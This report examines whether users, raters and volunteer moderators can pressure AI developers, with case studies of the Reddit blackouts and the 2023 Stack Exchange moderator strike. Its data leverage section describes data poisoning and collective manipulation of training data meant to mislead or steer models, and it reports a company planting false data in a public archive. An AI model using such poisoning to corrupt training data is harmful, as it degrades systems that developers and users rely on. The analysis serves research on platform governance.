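# Can organized users or data contributors shape the values AI developers build in?

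## What developers need from users and data contributors

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and releases AI models. The developer decides how a model behaves, what the public learns about it, and which uses and risks are unacceptable. These decisions are the model's built-in values. People outside the company rarely have a vote on them, but the company depends on customers who pay for its products and on data contributors. A data contributor is anyone whose text, images, clicks, ratings or labels help to train or test a model, whether or not they are paid.

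Users and data contributors sometimes act together to change what a company does. Volunteer moderators have closed their online communities in protest, subscribers have cancelled together, and paid raters have organized at work. Their chances of success depend a good deal on leverage, the ability to harm a developer or withhold a benefit until it changes a decision. A group has little leverage if the developer can easily replace what it supplies.

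### Where developers set a model's values

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It picks up facts and grammar, and also the attitudes and assumptions of the people who wrote the text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, and material from partner organizations. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), also lists commercially licensed collections and physical texts that the company acquired.

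Almost everyone who has posted in public therefore supplies data at this stage, but few of them can refuse. Both companies say their crawlers respect robots.txt (Anthropic adds "where appropriate"), a file in which a website's owner states which crawlers may collect its pages. Someone who posts on a company's forum doesn't control that file and can only delete old posts or stop writing new ones.

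Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers and on human ratings. In the standard method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Because the reward model also scores answers that no rater saw, the preferences of a fairly small group of raters can influence everything the assistant does. Raters usually work from the developer's instructions, though,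 so the preferences they record are only partly their own.

The data for this stage comes from crowd workers, users and professionals. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical report published with the models, Anthropic describes crowd workers, hired through data work platforms, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic may also train on a chat when the user presses a feedback button or otherwise allows it. OpenAI may use individuals' conversations on ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, and it has worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

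Developers have also found partial substitutes for all these people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models critique and revise their own answers against written principles during training, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback. Anthropic says Claude also uses these principles to produce synthetic training data. OpenAI used three of its earlier models to generate part of GPT-6 Astra's training data. Each substitute weakens the bargaining position of raters and users who might refuse to help. But developers still need them, and Anthropic's 2026 documents mention both the crowd workers and the human preference data.

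Written principles are a third place where developers set values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have and states that the text directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and behave safely. Outsiders advise on these documents. The Decoder reported that Anthropic sought comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits one major revision to external feedback and the company's own research.

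A developer could write a constitution for its model without outside help, so advisers have very little leverage if they refuse to take part. Publication matters more to protesters than consultation does. Anthropic argues that a public constitution lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. Publication also gives protesters specific sentences to object to and lets them compare earlier and later versions.

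Finally, developers set values through usage policies and contracts, which can differ even for the same model. Anthropic releases one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general access and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organizations. At this stage, the company needs customers and permission to operate. Governments can provide both, since they buy AI services and regulate them. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Subscribers can withhold only their money, as they tried to do in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

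### Exit and voice

Much of the research on user protest uses terms from economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman argued that when an organization gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice).

Exit hurts an organization but doesn't show it why people left. A company that loses 50,000 subscribers cannot tell from the cancellations alone whether the cause was the price, a better rival or a policy that people found repugnant. People who use voice explain their objections, but the company may lose nothing. Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have told it what was wrong.

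A boycott, a joint refusal to use or pay for a product, combines exit with voice. Participants leave, say why, and often say what would bring them back. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) interprets Hirschman as arguing that exit and voice are each often more powerful when the other is present, with boycotts as the example.

Whether people leave or speak up depends partly on how hard it is to leave. Leaving is fairly easy for most users of AI products. In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (March 2026), Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist who has studied these tactics for years, points out that AI products are easier to leave than many earlier digital services because chat histories are mostly text and simple to export. This makes a threat to leave credible, but it also means that unhappy users can leave without telling anyone, and a developer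 can learn little from that. But people attached to one particular model can't get it from a rival. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest against OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, concludes that such users saw no real exit and so turned to collective voice.

### Data leverage

Hirschman's dissatisfied customer could withhold money. Users of search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots can also withhold the data these products learn from. Vincent told Quartz that "every customer of a tech company is in a sense an employee". *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of this idea, defines data leverage as the power that comes from a technology's dependence on data people generate. A group exerts it by harming a company's technology or helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do either.

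They distinguish three ways of doing this. In a data strike, people jointly withhold or delete their data, with or without leaving the product. In data poisoning, they contribute data meant to mislead. For example, someone who hates pop music might leave a pop playlist running in an empty room so that the recommendation system makes wrong predictions about people with similar tastes. Conscious data contribution, which Vincent and Hecht had earlier proposed in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*, means giving one's data to a competitor whose conduct one prefers. Later research studies algorithmic collective action, in which a group coordinates changes to its own data so that a model trained on it behaves differently. This overlaps with data poisoning, though the aim may be to steer the model rather than damage it.

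In a data strike, users withhold data from a company, whereas in a boycott they withhold money. An Amazon customer who keeps buying but stops leaving ratings and reviews is on a data strike. One who stops buying but leaves ten years of reviews up is boycotting, and Amazon keeps that data. Similarly, a chatbot subscriber who switches off the training setting and keeps paying is on a data strike, while one who cancels but keeps posting on public websites is boycotting a company that may still collect those posts. People often confuse the two in practice. Vincent and colleagues cite a study of people who left the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app also tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

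Vincent and colleagues compare the three levers by how hard they are to use and what they might achieve:

| Lever | Main obstacles | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Participants get a worse service; deletion needs a legal right | Little effect | Potentially huge effect |
| Data poisoning | Time, skill and coordination; may be illegal; companies work to detect it | Potentially huge effect | Could make a dataset unusable |
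| Conscious data contribution | Data must be portable; may expose other people's information | Large benefit to a small competitor | Each further participant adds less |

The pattern in the last two columns comes mostly from diminishing returns. A model improves quickly with its first data and slowly with later data. A small strike therefore does little to weaken the model of a company that already has billions of examples, as simulations of such strikes also suggest. The same data helps a small competitor a great deal, because its model is still improving quickly. Helping the competitor puts pressure on the original company only if the competitor can then win customers, which also takes capital and users willing to switch.

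Even after a company deletes data, it can keep the model trained on it, a practice Vincent and colleagues call data laundering. They cite one precedent against this, a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Poisoning is similarly limited, because if the company finds and removes the false data, the campaign has the same effect as a data strike.

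The framework predates ChatGPT, and larger training sets have since weakened ordinary users' leverage. Vincent accepts this in the *Short Guide* but argues that leverage has moved toward scarce data. As developers adapt general models to specialized fields, they need experts who can produce material and judge the model's answers, and for some tasks only a handful of such people exist. Licensed and synthetic data, in this view, also shift leverage toward whatever remains scarce. That seems plausible for specialists, but it offers much less to the millions of people who have each contributed a few thousand forum posts.

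The framework explains how a group could make a company's model worse, or a competitor's model better, but not whether the company would then change its behaviour. Vincent and colleagues left that question to later research. A company may prefer to accept a slightly worse model.

### Three questions for every case

A concession is a change the developer or platform makes in the direction the protesters asked for, and many concessions have nothing to do with built-in values. Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech?* (2021), a plain-language account of data leverage, names new privacy practices and profit sharing among the things users might win. Profit sharing would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, as would a lower subscription price or higher pay for raters. Changes in access are harder to classify. A company that brings back a retired model restores behaviour that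 some users valued, but it may not change how it builds the next one. Here, changes in model behaviour, transparency and safety commitments count as changes in built-in values, while changes in price, access or payment count separately.

A dispute in June 2026 was clearly about values rather than money, since it concerned a model's behaviour and its developer's openness about that behaviour. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models, and that users would not know when this happened. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was among those who drew attention to the passage. Anthropic dropped the undisclosed limit after an outcry from researchers.

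The second question, and usually the hardest, is whether the pressure caused the change. In the Fable episode, the link between the outcry and the reversal is Willison's interpretation. Several kinds of pressure also tend to arrive at once. Vincent's *Short Guide* describes a few weeks in early 2026 that brought a boycott of OpenAI, a surge in use of Claude, a pop star's endorsement and demands for explanation from the companies' own employees, and it calls these "pretty noisy signals". Protesters often create the overlap on purpose. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) follows Chinese users who lost their AI companions and organized boycotts and negative reviews while also appealing to regulators, the media and the courts. The study documents how they justified these tactics but does not establish that any of them affected a decision. If the provider had given way, the sequence of events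 alone would not have shown which tactic was responsible.

The pressures also affect one another. A boycott may attract journalists, whose articles may embarrass employees, who may then persuade an executive. In that case the boycott was a cause, but it worked through the staff and might have failed at a company with more compliant employees. Alternatively, employees may have persuaded the executive before any subscriber cancelled.

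A change that comes soon after a protest is weak evidence that the protest caused it, because companies often revise their models and policies. The evidence is stronger when the change matches a demand that only the protesters were making, or when similar companies that faced no protest left their policies alone. Internal records of the decision would be better still, but outsiders seldom see them. Company statements can mislead in either direction, since thanking users for their feedback is good publicity and denying that a protest had any influence may discourage the next one. They can also be too vague to help. When OpenAI attributed its 2025 revision of the Model Spec to both external feedback and its own research, readers could not tell which had produced which change.

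The third question is whether the change lasted. Developers replace models quickly, and a concession tied to one model can disappear with it. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so OpenAI would have to train in again any behaviour that users had won in a predecessor. Written rules can outlast a model, but the company can change them, perhaps after the protesters have resubscribed and stopped paying attention.

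## The Reddit moderator blackouts of 2015 and 2023

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, each run by volunteer moderators who write its rules and remove posts that break them. It matters to AI developers mainly as a source of training data. Google and OpenAI have both said that they trained language models on Reddit posts, as Fortune (2023) reported. Until 2024 moderators could make a community private whenever they liked, which shut out everyone except its members. Moderators of thousands of communities have twice used this setting together to pressure the company, a tactic they call a blackout. Reddit gave way within hours in 2015, but in 2023 it refused to negotiate, and most of the communities soon reopened.

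### The 2015 blackout

The first protest began on 2 July 2015, after Reddit dismissed an employee who helped moderators run live question-and-answer sessions with notable people. Moderators of r/IamA, the community that hosted the sessions, learned of the dismissal during one of them. They closed the community while they decided what to do, and moderators of other large communities then closed theirs. Matias (2016), in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, traces the anger to an older grievance, since moderators had already been asking for better software and more coordination with the company. The firing led people who had dismissed the idea of a blackout to support it.

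Moderators of 2,278 communities, about 4 percent of those active at the time, took part in the 2015 blackout. They didn't ask to be paid. Reddit conceded within hours and allocated resources to moderators' needs. Ellen Pao, the chief executive, stepped down the following week. Less than two months after the blackout, Reddit also appointed a chief technical officer, a post it had never had before, in part to give moderators better software.

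The new resources were very probably a result of the blackout, since they came so quickly and matched what moderators had asked for. Pao's resignation is harder to attribute, because the company was already under pressure from racist and bullying groups it had recently banned. Moderators also had allies on the staff, and some moderators told Matias they saw the blackout as a way to strengthen employees who were already arguing their case.

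In *Going Dark* (2016), Matias examined which of 52,735 active communities joined the 2015 blackout. Matias proposed explanations in public Reddit threads, revised them with the people who replied and then tested them statistically. According to Matias's summary for the Social Media Collective (2016), a research group at Microsoft, communities were more likely to join if they had more moderators, or if their moderators had more work, did riskier work or were active in communities about Reddit itself. Communities were less likely to join if their moderators participated heavily in them.

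These results suggest that the protest spread largely through ties among moderators, and ordinary members did not always agree with it. Some moderators held votes, but one network of communities stayed open after one of its communities had voted to close. Other communities censured or ejected moderators who had joined the protest without consulting them.

The gains were also incomplete. Eight years later, many moderators still relied on outside apps for features that Reddit's own app lacked.

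### Reddit starts charging for its data

Those outside apps depended on Reddit's API, which lets other programs read and post to the site. AI companies could also use it to collect training text. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would start charging heavy users of the API. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, argued that people write things on Reddit that they would otherwise say only in therapy, or never, and that the company did not need to give this material to "some of the largest companies in the world for free". Search Engine Journal reported that the new terms required developers to get Reddit's approval before training language models on its content.

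AI was only part of the reason Reddit began charging for requests. The company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huffman said it had to become self-sustaining. The price was 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Reddit said 98 percent of apps would stay within the free allowance, but the most popular ones would not. Christian Selig, the developer of the app Apollo, estimated its bill at about $20 million a year. Huffman disputed this figure and said supporting such apps cost Reddit about $10 million a year in infrastructure alone.

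### The June 2023 blackout

Moderators began closing their communities on 12 June. *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums* (Grantham-Philips, 2023) put the number at nearly 9,000 of more than 100,000 active communities, though other counts were lower. The closed communities included r/music and r/videos, each with tens of millions of subscribers. So many closed at once that the site went down for a time. Support was far from universal. GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout* found that r/Depression stayed open and that none of its posts during the first 48 hours mentioned the protest.

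The main demand was for lower charges, so that popular apps could survive. Moderators also feared losing tools they used to remove spam and hateful posts, and blind users feared losing apps that worked with screen readers. *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024), a collection of the notices that communities posted, describes a wider suspicion that Reddit would later degrade the site and remove older features people liked. Moderators at Stack Exchange went on strike that same month over AI policy, but none of the main demands at Reddit would have given contributors a say over AI training. A general price cut would also have made their posts cheaper for AI developers.

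Huffman told the Associated Press that the charges were "a business decision that we're not negotiating on". In a memo to staff, he predicted that the blackout "will pass", according to *Reddit protest blackouts crushed*, a news feature. Most communities had committed to only two days, so the company knew roughly how long it had to wait. Moderators disagreed about what to do next.

Reddit also pressured communities that stayed closed by writing to their moderators and suggesting that it would remove them if they did not reopen, according to *Reddit blackout moderation lessons elon musk*. Reddit denied that it was punishing protest and cited existing rules that let it replace moderators who abandoned a community or kept a large one private against members' wishes. Huffman compared moderators to "landed gentry" and suggested letting users vote them out. This exploited the fact that many moderators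 had no mandate from their members, as the arguments of 2015 had already shown.

More than 4,000 communities were still taking part in the blackout on 16 June. Shortly before the new limits took effect, the number had fallen to just over 2,000, according to a tracker cited by Peters, a reporter at The Verge. Reddit said that more than 96 percent of its 5,000 busiest communities were open.

### What Reddit conceded

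Reddit made its clearest concession before the blackout started, when it exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps from the charges. By then, more than 1,000 communities had signed up for the blackout, and the moderators of r/Blind had just said they would join. Gizmodo reported that by 15 June Reddit had signed agreements with three of the apps, RedReader, Dystopia and Luna. The exemption addressed a specific complaint within days, so the protest probably caused it, but through the threat of a blackout and the bad publicity rather than lost traffic.

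Reddit's exemption from API fees for accessibility apps was narrow. It excluded Apollo, RIF (Reddit is Fun) and BaconReader because they made money, even though some of them had good accessibility features, according to Engadget's *Reddit says some accessibility apps won’t have to pay for its API*.

Reddit also promised to keep access free for moderation tools and bots, and it published a plan to make the moderation features in its own apps more accessible. Some of those improvements had begun to appear by the end of June. *Reddit accessibility improvements mobile apps moderation tools* quotes a moderator who still thought it cruel to make disabled people give up tools they depended on. It is less clear that the protest secured free access for bots, because Reddit relied on them to keep its site usable and had good reason to protect them anyway.

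All these concessions concerned price, access or the design of Reddit's own apps, and none changed the values built into any AI model. Reddit did not concede the central demand, and it cut off the main third-party apps on 1 July.

### What happened to the apps' users

*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these users then left. Reddit's data does not show which app a comment was posted from, but each major app had its own subreddit for discussion and fault reports. So the researchers counted anyone who posted in any of six apps' subreddits between January and November 2023 as an app user. This gave them 9,125 people, who had written 5.36 million comments across Reddit in that period. The researchers compared the four months before the protest and shutdown with the four months after.

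| Daily average | February–May | August–November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users in the sample | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by the sample | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| All active users in the sample's ten favourite large communities | 127,200 | 126,725 | No significant change |

The timing links much of the loss to the shutdown. On 30 June, the apps' last day, 331 people in the sample made their final comment, compared with about six on an ordinary day. Activity among users who had threatened to leave fell about twice as much as in the sample as a whole, although more than half of it remained. The researchers found these users by searching for phrases such as "goodbye reddit" and checking the matches by hand, leaving out vague ones.

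The 22 percent figure is only a rough estimate of how many people the shutdown drove away. It may understate departures because the sample includes people who first posted in an app's subreddit after the shutdown, and so had not left. But there was no comparison group of similar users who had always used the official app. At six people a day, about 1,100 of the 9,125 would have stopped commenting over six months anyway, though they may not have been the most active. People who discuss an app in its own forum are also probably more attached to it than most of its users. The data excludes people who read Reddit without posting, and it ends in November 2023, too early to show a slow decline.

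The study's finding of no overall effect is good evidence against a mass departure, but it cannot rule out a small loss. Apollo claimed about 900,000 daily users, and the researchers estimate that the other apps had about as many combined. If 22 percent of these users left, Reddit lost about 400,000 of its 73 million daily users, or half a percent. Activity in the ten large communities varied too much from day to day for a fall that small to be noticeable.

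Losing a small number of users would have done Reddit little harm, because these apps did not show its advertisements. Reddit lost no advertising income directly when a user left, and it gained about $12 a year from each one who switched to the official app. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the shutdown earned Reddit an extra $16 million to $18 million a year. Selig's estimate of Apollo's bill works out at about $22 per daily user, well above what Reddit could expect to earn from showing that person advertisements.

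Users who left also had no comparable site to go to. Lemmy, a smaller network of forums, grew from 1,385 active users to about 69,000 between June and July, then fell to around 32,000. For most people, installing the official app was much easier than finding another site with the same discussions.

The researchers also suggest that the protest looked larger than the discontent behind it, because moderators could shut out millions of people who had never used the apps. That seems plausible, but they counted comments and did not ask people about their motives.

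Departures appear to have little influence within individual communities as well. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* follows 316 communities with public disputes over moderation between 2020 and 2022. Rules and moderator teams changed more often when members complained more about moderators, but these changes had little or no association with members leaving. The findings are only correlational, and they concern pressure on volunteer moderators, who have no advertising income to protect.

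### Data sales and the 2024 rule

By 2024 Reddit had agreed to sell AI companies access to its data in deals worth more than $200 million over three years. One deal reportedly brought in about $60 million a year, or about 7 percent of Reddit's 2023 revenue. The people who wrote the posts received nothing, as Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible* observed.

They gained no say over training either. The 2023 terms require a developer to get Reddit's permission, but not that of the user who wrote the post. Yet users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts, as Techdirt noted when it criticized Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity and others for collecting Reddit content through Google's results. Reddit's charges for data access did restrict AI developers' free use of the site, but the company had planned them before the protest,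 and it kept the money and control over access.

The 2023 blackout's most lasting effect on Reddit's rules was to make another blackout much harder. Since September 2024, moderators have needed the company's approval to make a public community private, which had been their main means of protest. They also need approval to label a community as adult, which some had done in protest because Reddit does not run advertisements in such communities. Laura Nestler, Reddit's vice president of community, wrote that people had used the old settings "to break the platform and violate our rules".

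### What moderators could withhold

By making their communities private, moderators withheld readers from Reddit, and therefore advertising income, through a setting that the company could override. This differed from a data strike because members could keep posting and the archives stayed on Reddit's servers, where the company could still license them.

Moderators could also have withheld their valuable work. Matias cites professional moderation prices of 4 to 25 cents per comment in 2014. The 316 communities in the later study averaged about 5,000 comments a day, so at those prices each would have cost roughly $200 to $1,250 a day to moderate. But Reddit did not need to pay professionals if it could find other volunteers, and a moderator who was replaced lost a community that might have taken years to build. Individual moderators probably had more to fear from being replaced than Reddit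 had from a mass resignation.

Reddit had more to lose by giving in in 2023 than in 2015, which helps to explain the different outcomes. In 2015 moderators wanted better software and more attention from the company, which would also have made Reddit run better. In 2023 they wanted the company to give up income and control over its data just as it was trying to impress investors. The 2015 protest also surprised a company already in difficulty, while most communities in 2023 announced in advance that they would stop after two days. With only two blackouts to compare, it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Schmitz and Samory (2025), in *From Volunteerism to Corporatization*, see both protests as responses to the company's growing control over a site that volunteers had largely run.

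That control has continued to grow. In September 2026 Reddit said that it would end RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts from outside the site, on 13 November and close public API access in March 2027. It said it was ending RSS because of AI scraping. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that Reddit's existing data agreements will continue. The older version of the site, which protesters in 2023 had feared losing, will soon be open only to moderators and people who have used it in the past six months. *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Huffman announced a move to a mainly logged-in site in October, although about 59 percent of daily visitors were then browsing without logging in.

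Constantin (2026) reported in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that moderators objected to the September changes in replies to the announcement. Reddit still treated them better than other users, offering them a replacement for RSS alerts and telling everyone else that there would be none. But the free API access it had promised their bots in 2023 will not last in its original form. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to Reddit's own developer platform. Reddit is paying $1,000 for each eligible move from a $1 million fund, which is enough for 1,000 moves.

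Reddit is also becoming less dependent on moderators' labour. Its Rules Hub uses language models to check whether a post violates the intent of a community's rules. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reported in August that more than 700 communities had tested it. Moderators still write the rules and choose whether the system removes posts or only flags them. But if the system works well, Reddit could run a community with fewer volunteers, and a walkout would do the company less harm.

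## Volunteer protests over AI policy at Stack Exchange and Wikipedia

Volunteers at Stack Exchange also stopped work in June 2023, in a dispute directly about AI, which had been only in the background of Reddit's dispute over prices. Stack Exchange is a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites, the largest of which, Stack Overflow, is for programmers. One company, known by both names, runs them all. Users whose posts attract enough votes gain limited moderation powers, and each site also has a few moderators, mostly elected, who have wider powers. The strike lasted two months and ended in a written agreement with the company. In 2024, other users tried to withdraw their answers in protest at a deal with OpenAI, but they won no concessions. Wikipedia's editors stopped an AI feature in June 2025 without striking.

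### The instruction to moderators

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many newcomers pasted its answers into Stack Exchange sites to earn reputation points, often without checking them. Stack Overflow's moderators banned such answers in December. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that the moderators consulted the company first and meant the ban to be temporary, and that the company then let each site choose its own rule.

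On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI-generated content. The full text, published two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023), accepted only an author's freely given admission as evidence that a post was AI-written. A phrase obviously copied from ChatGPT, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone who repeatedly posted poor answers if they gave poor quality as the reason. The next day the company released a shorter public version, which asked for a "very strict standard of evidence", according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), but moderators could not tell users how much further the private version went.

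The company worried mainly about false accusations. It had run AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and they wrongly labelled 32 percent as AI-written. Outside research suggested the error rate was far higher for people writing in a second language. Users in Pakistan were receiving 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected from their share of activity, while users in the United States were receiving 0.6 times as many. But as one commenter pointed out, people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. The strikers also told IT Brew that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions.

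Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, later reported in *GPT on the platform* that the share of frequent answerers suspended within three weeks had risen from 0.4 to 6.6 percent. If all those suspensions were correct, Stack Overflow should have been receiving at least 330 AI-written answers a week, but the company estimated 70 to 100. It based its estimate on the drafts that the site saves automatically, because someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who types one.

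That is a reasonable way to spot careless pasting, though it would miss people who pasted an answer and then spent time rewording it. The company also admitted that it could not identify which suspensions were mistaken. Some innocent people had probably been temporarily suspended, but neither side could show how many.

### The strike

The strike began on 5 June with an open letter. The strikers wanted the company to withdraw the instruction and let moderators enforce the bans their communities had chosen. They also wanted it to publish the private text and consult users before making major changes.

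By 9 June more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. A notice on the astronomy site, *June 5 strike who what when why and how to join* (2023), reported 125 current moderators and 1,500 people in total by 27 June. Beaudette told IT Brew that this was a "small number of moderators (22%)". The percentage was about right, but Mithical, a moderator who helped write the letter, said that the signatories included most of the network's most active moderation teams. The signatures may also have understated participation in the strike, since some moderators on the mathematics site never signed but did little moderating for about four weeks, and more than 500 user reports piled up there.

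Strikers stopped handling reports, reviewing posts and voting. The volunteers behind SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, switched it off. Mithical said spam now often stayed up for half an hour or more. The effect was greatest on Stack Overflow. One moderator told Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (*AI Didn't Start the Fire*, 2025) that its queues would fill up immediately, while a smaller site could manage for days.

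The strikers mainly withheld labour, though they disagreed about whether to stop posting answers. Unlike Reddit's moderators, they did not shut readers out. Reddit could threaten to reopen closed communities, but Stack Exchange needed people to handle its reports, and they had to be able to judge whether an answer about, say, algebraic topology was spam, a duplicate or nonsense.

Wu and colleagues studied 2,070 public messages and interviewed 14 users, moderators and former staff. They conclude that the AI instruction triggered the strike, but that years of worsening relations had led up to it. Many people mentioned the company's unexplained removal of a well-known moderator in 2019, which had led others to resign. One former moderator thought that the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. These recollections come from a small group, the minority who answered the researchers'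 invitation, and were gathered more than a year after the strike. Still, they are supported by messages written during the strike, in which moderators insisted that they were not acting out of hatred for AI.

### The missing data dump

A second dispute arose two days into the strike, when a user noticed that the June data dump had not appeared. Every quarter, the company had been uploading this file of all the network's public posts to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. It is used by researchers and by projects that supply offline copies to prisons and remote places. AMtwo, a former database engineer at the company, later wrote that the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had personally ordered the uploads stopped on 28 March. The chief technology officer said the company stopped the uploads to protect the data from misuse by companies building language models.

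Strikers added the return of the data dump to their demands, and by late June the company had restored it. The strike was probably one of several causes. In *The data dump diversion*, jlericson (2023), a former employee, credits the company's engineers with a large part in the reversal. The site's co-founder Jeff Atwood also publicly sided with the users. Beaudette maintained that the company had only ever meant to pause the uploads.

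This demand shows that the strike had little to do with withholding data from AI developers. The dump was the easiest way for anyone, including a developer, to get the whole archive for free. Many contributors resented AI companies for using their answers without credit, but they cared more about keeping the archive open, and they gave up a possible source of leverage by defending it.

### The settlement

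The strikers elected three representatives, who met three company representatives on a private chat server that neither side fully controlled. After several weeks, the representatives announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators then voted 50 to 0 and other supporters 130 to 7 to end the strike, and the organizers called it off on 7 August.

Under the agreement, moderators could again remove posts as AI-written if they found one strong sign or several weaker ones. Staff and volunteers would develop the list of signs together. The company kept the list secret at the moderators' request, so that posters could not use it to avoid detection. Stack Exchange formally rescinded the May instruction. Beaudette also apologized to moderators who had felt accused of racism, though the agreement did not require him to. One moderator commented that things were much as they had been before, apart from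 the length of suspensions.

The remaining terms limited what the company could do next:

- Moderators would have at least seven business days to review any binding policy for the whole network.
- Staff could not order moderators to act against users unless a public policy supported the order.
- Moderators could vote on whether the company had broken its agreement with them. Under provisional figures, at least 20 percent of them had to vote and 90 percent of those voting had to agree. The company would then have to reverse its action and apologize.
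- The company would go on providing the data dumps and two related services free of charge for the community's benefit.

Few protests leave such good evidence that they caused a change. Moderators had objected privately to the May instruction without success. After they withheld their work for two months, the company changed the instruction as they had asked, and its negotiator publicly confirmed the terms. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, a study of the strike, also finds that the negotiations altered how the company controls the platform.

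The moderators accepted a new duty: if a suspended user appealed, they had to be able to tell staff which signs they had relied on. This partly addressed the company's concern about false accusations and may have made it easier for the company to concede.

### Which terms lasted

The main concession has lasted. Stack Overflow's policy page still banned AI-generated answers in July 2026, three years after the strike.

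The promise about data fared worse. Even in 2023 it came with the condition that companies building models would pay for access. DevClass reported that some members thought this improper because the licence on their posts allows any use that gives credit. In July 2024 the company stopped uploading the dump to the Internet Archive and moved it to its own servers. Users then had to request each site's file separately and accept conditions. One condition, quoted in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, barred them from passing the data to anyone else without permission.

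AMtwo argued that the company had broken several promises. It had switched off the old system before the new one was ready, and it had surveyed users about a related service but never about the dump. AMtwo had been laid off the previous year and was hardly neutral, but the complaint about the conditions on the dump is strong. The dump was still free, but the posts' licence forbids anyone who shares them from adding restrictions, and a ban on passing them on is plainly a restriction. One volunteer asked in August 2024 for permission to keep a public copy and was still waiting a year later.

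Volunteers now assemble the files and upload them to the Internet Archive themselves. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), one of these unofficial releases, warns that the company began inserting false data into the dumps in June 2025, presumably to trace copies. The volunteers publish instructions for filtering out the false data, though they had found none in the December release. Here a company used data poisoning, usually discussed as a tactic for users against companies, on an archive its users had written.

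The agreement also did not restore much trust. In *How to fix Stack Overflow*, an essay from the following April, the Stack Overflow moderator LunarWatcher (2024) complains of a long series of badly planned features since the dispute began, while the community's old requests went unanswered. Some contributors left for Codidact, a non-profit alternative, but most stayed where the readers were. One of those who left told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

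### Deleting answers in 2024

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, after making a similar deal with Google earlier that year. It sells AI companies continuous access to its public posts through a subscription service called OverflowAPI, for training and fine-tuning language models. The users who wrote the answers are not paid.

Some contributors tried to withdraw their answers. Stack Overflow does not let users delete an answer once the asker has accepted it, so several replaced their text with a protest message. One game developer reported that moderators reversed the edits within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. Others described similar treatment. The site had long treated this kind of editing as vandalism, because an answer may be useful to thousands of people besides its author. The partnership with OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI had agreed to credit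 Stack Overflow's content in ChatGPT, but that commitment was part of the original announcement, not a response to the protest.

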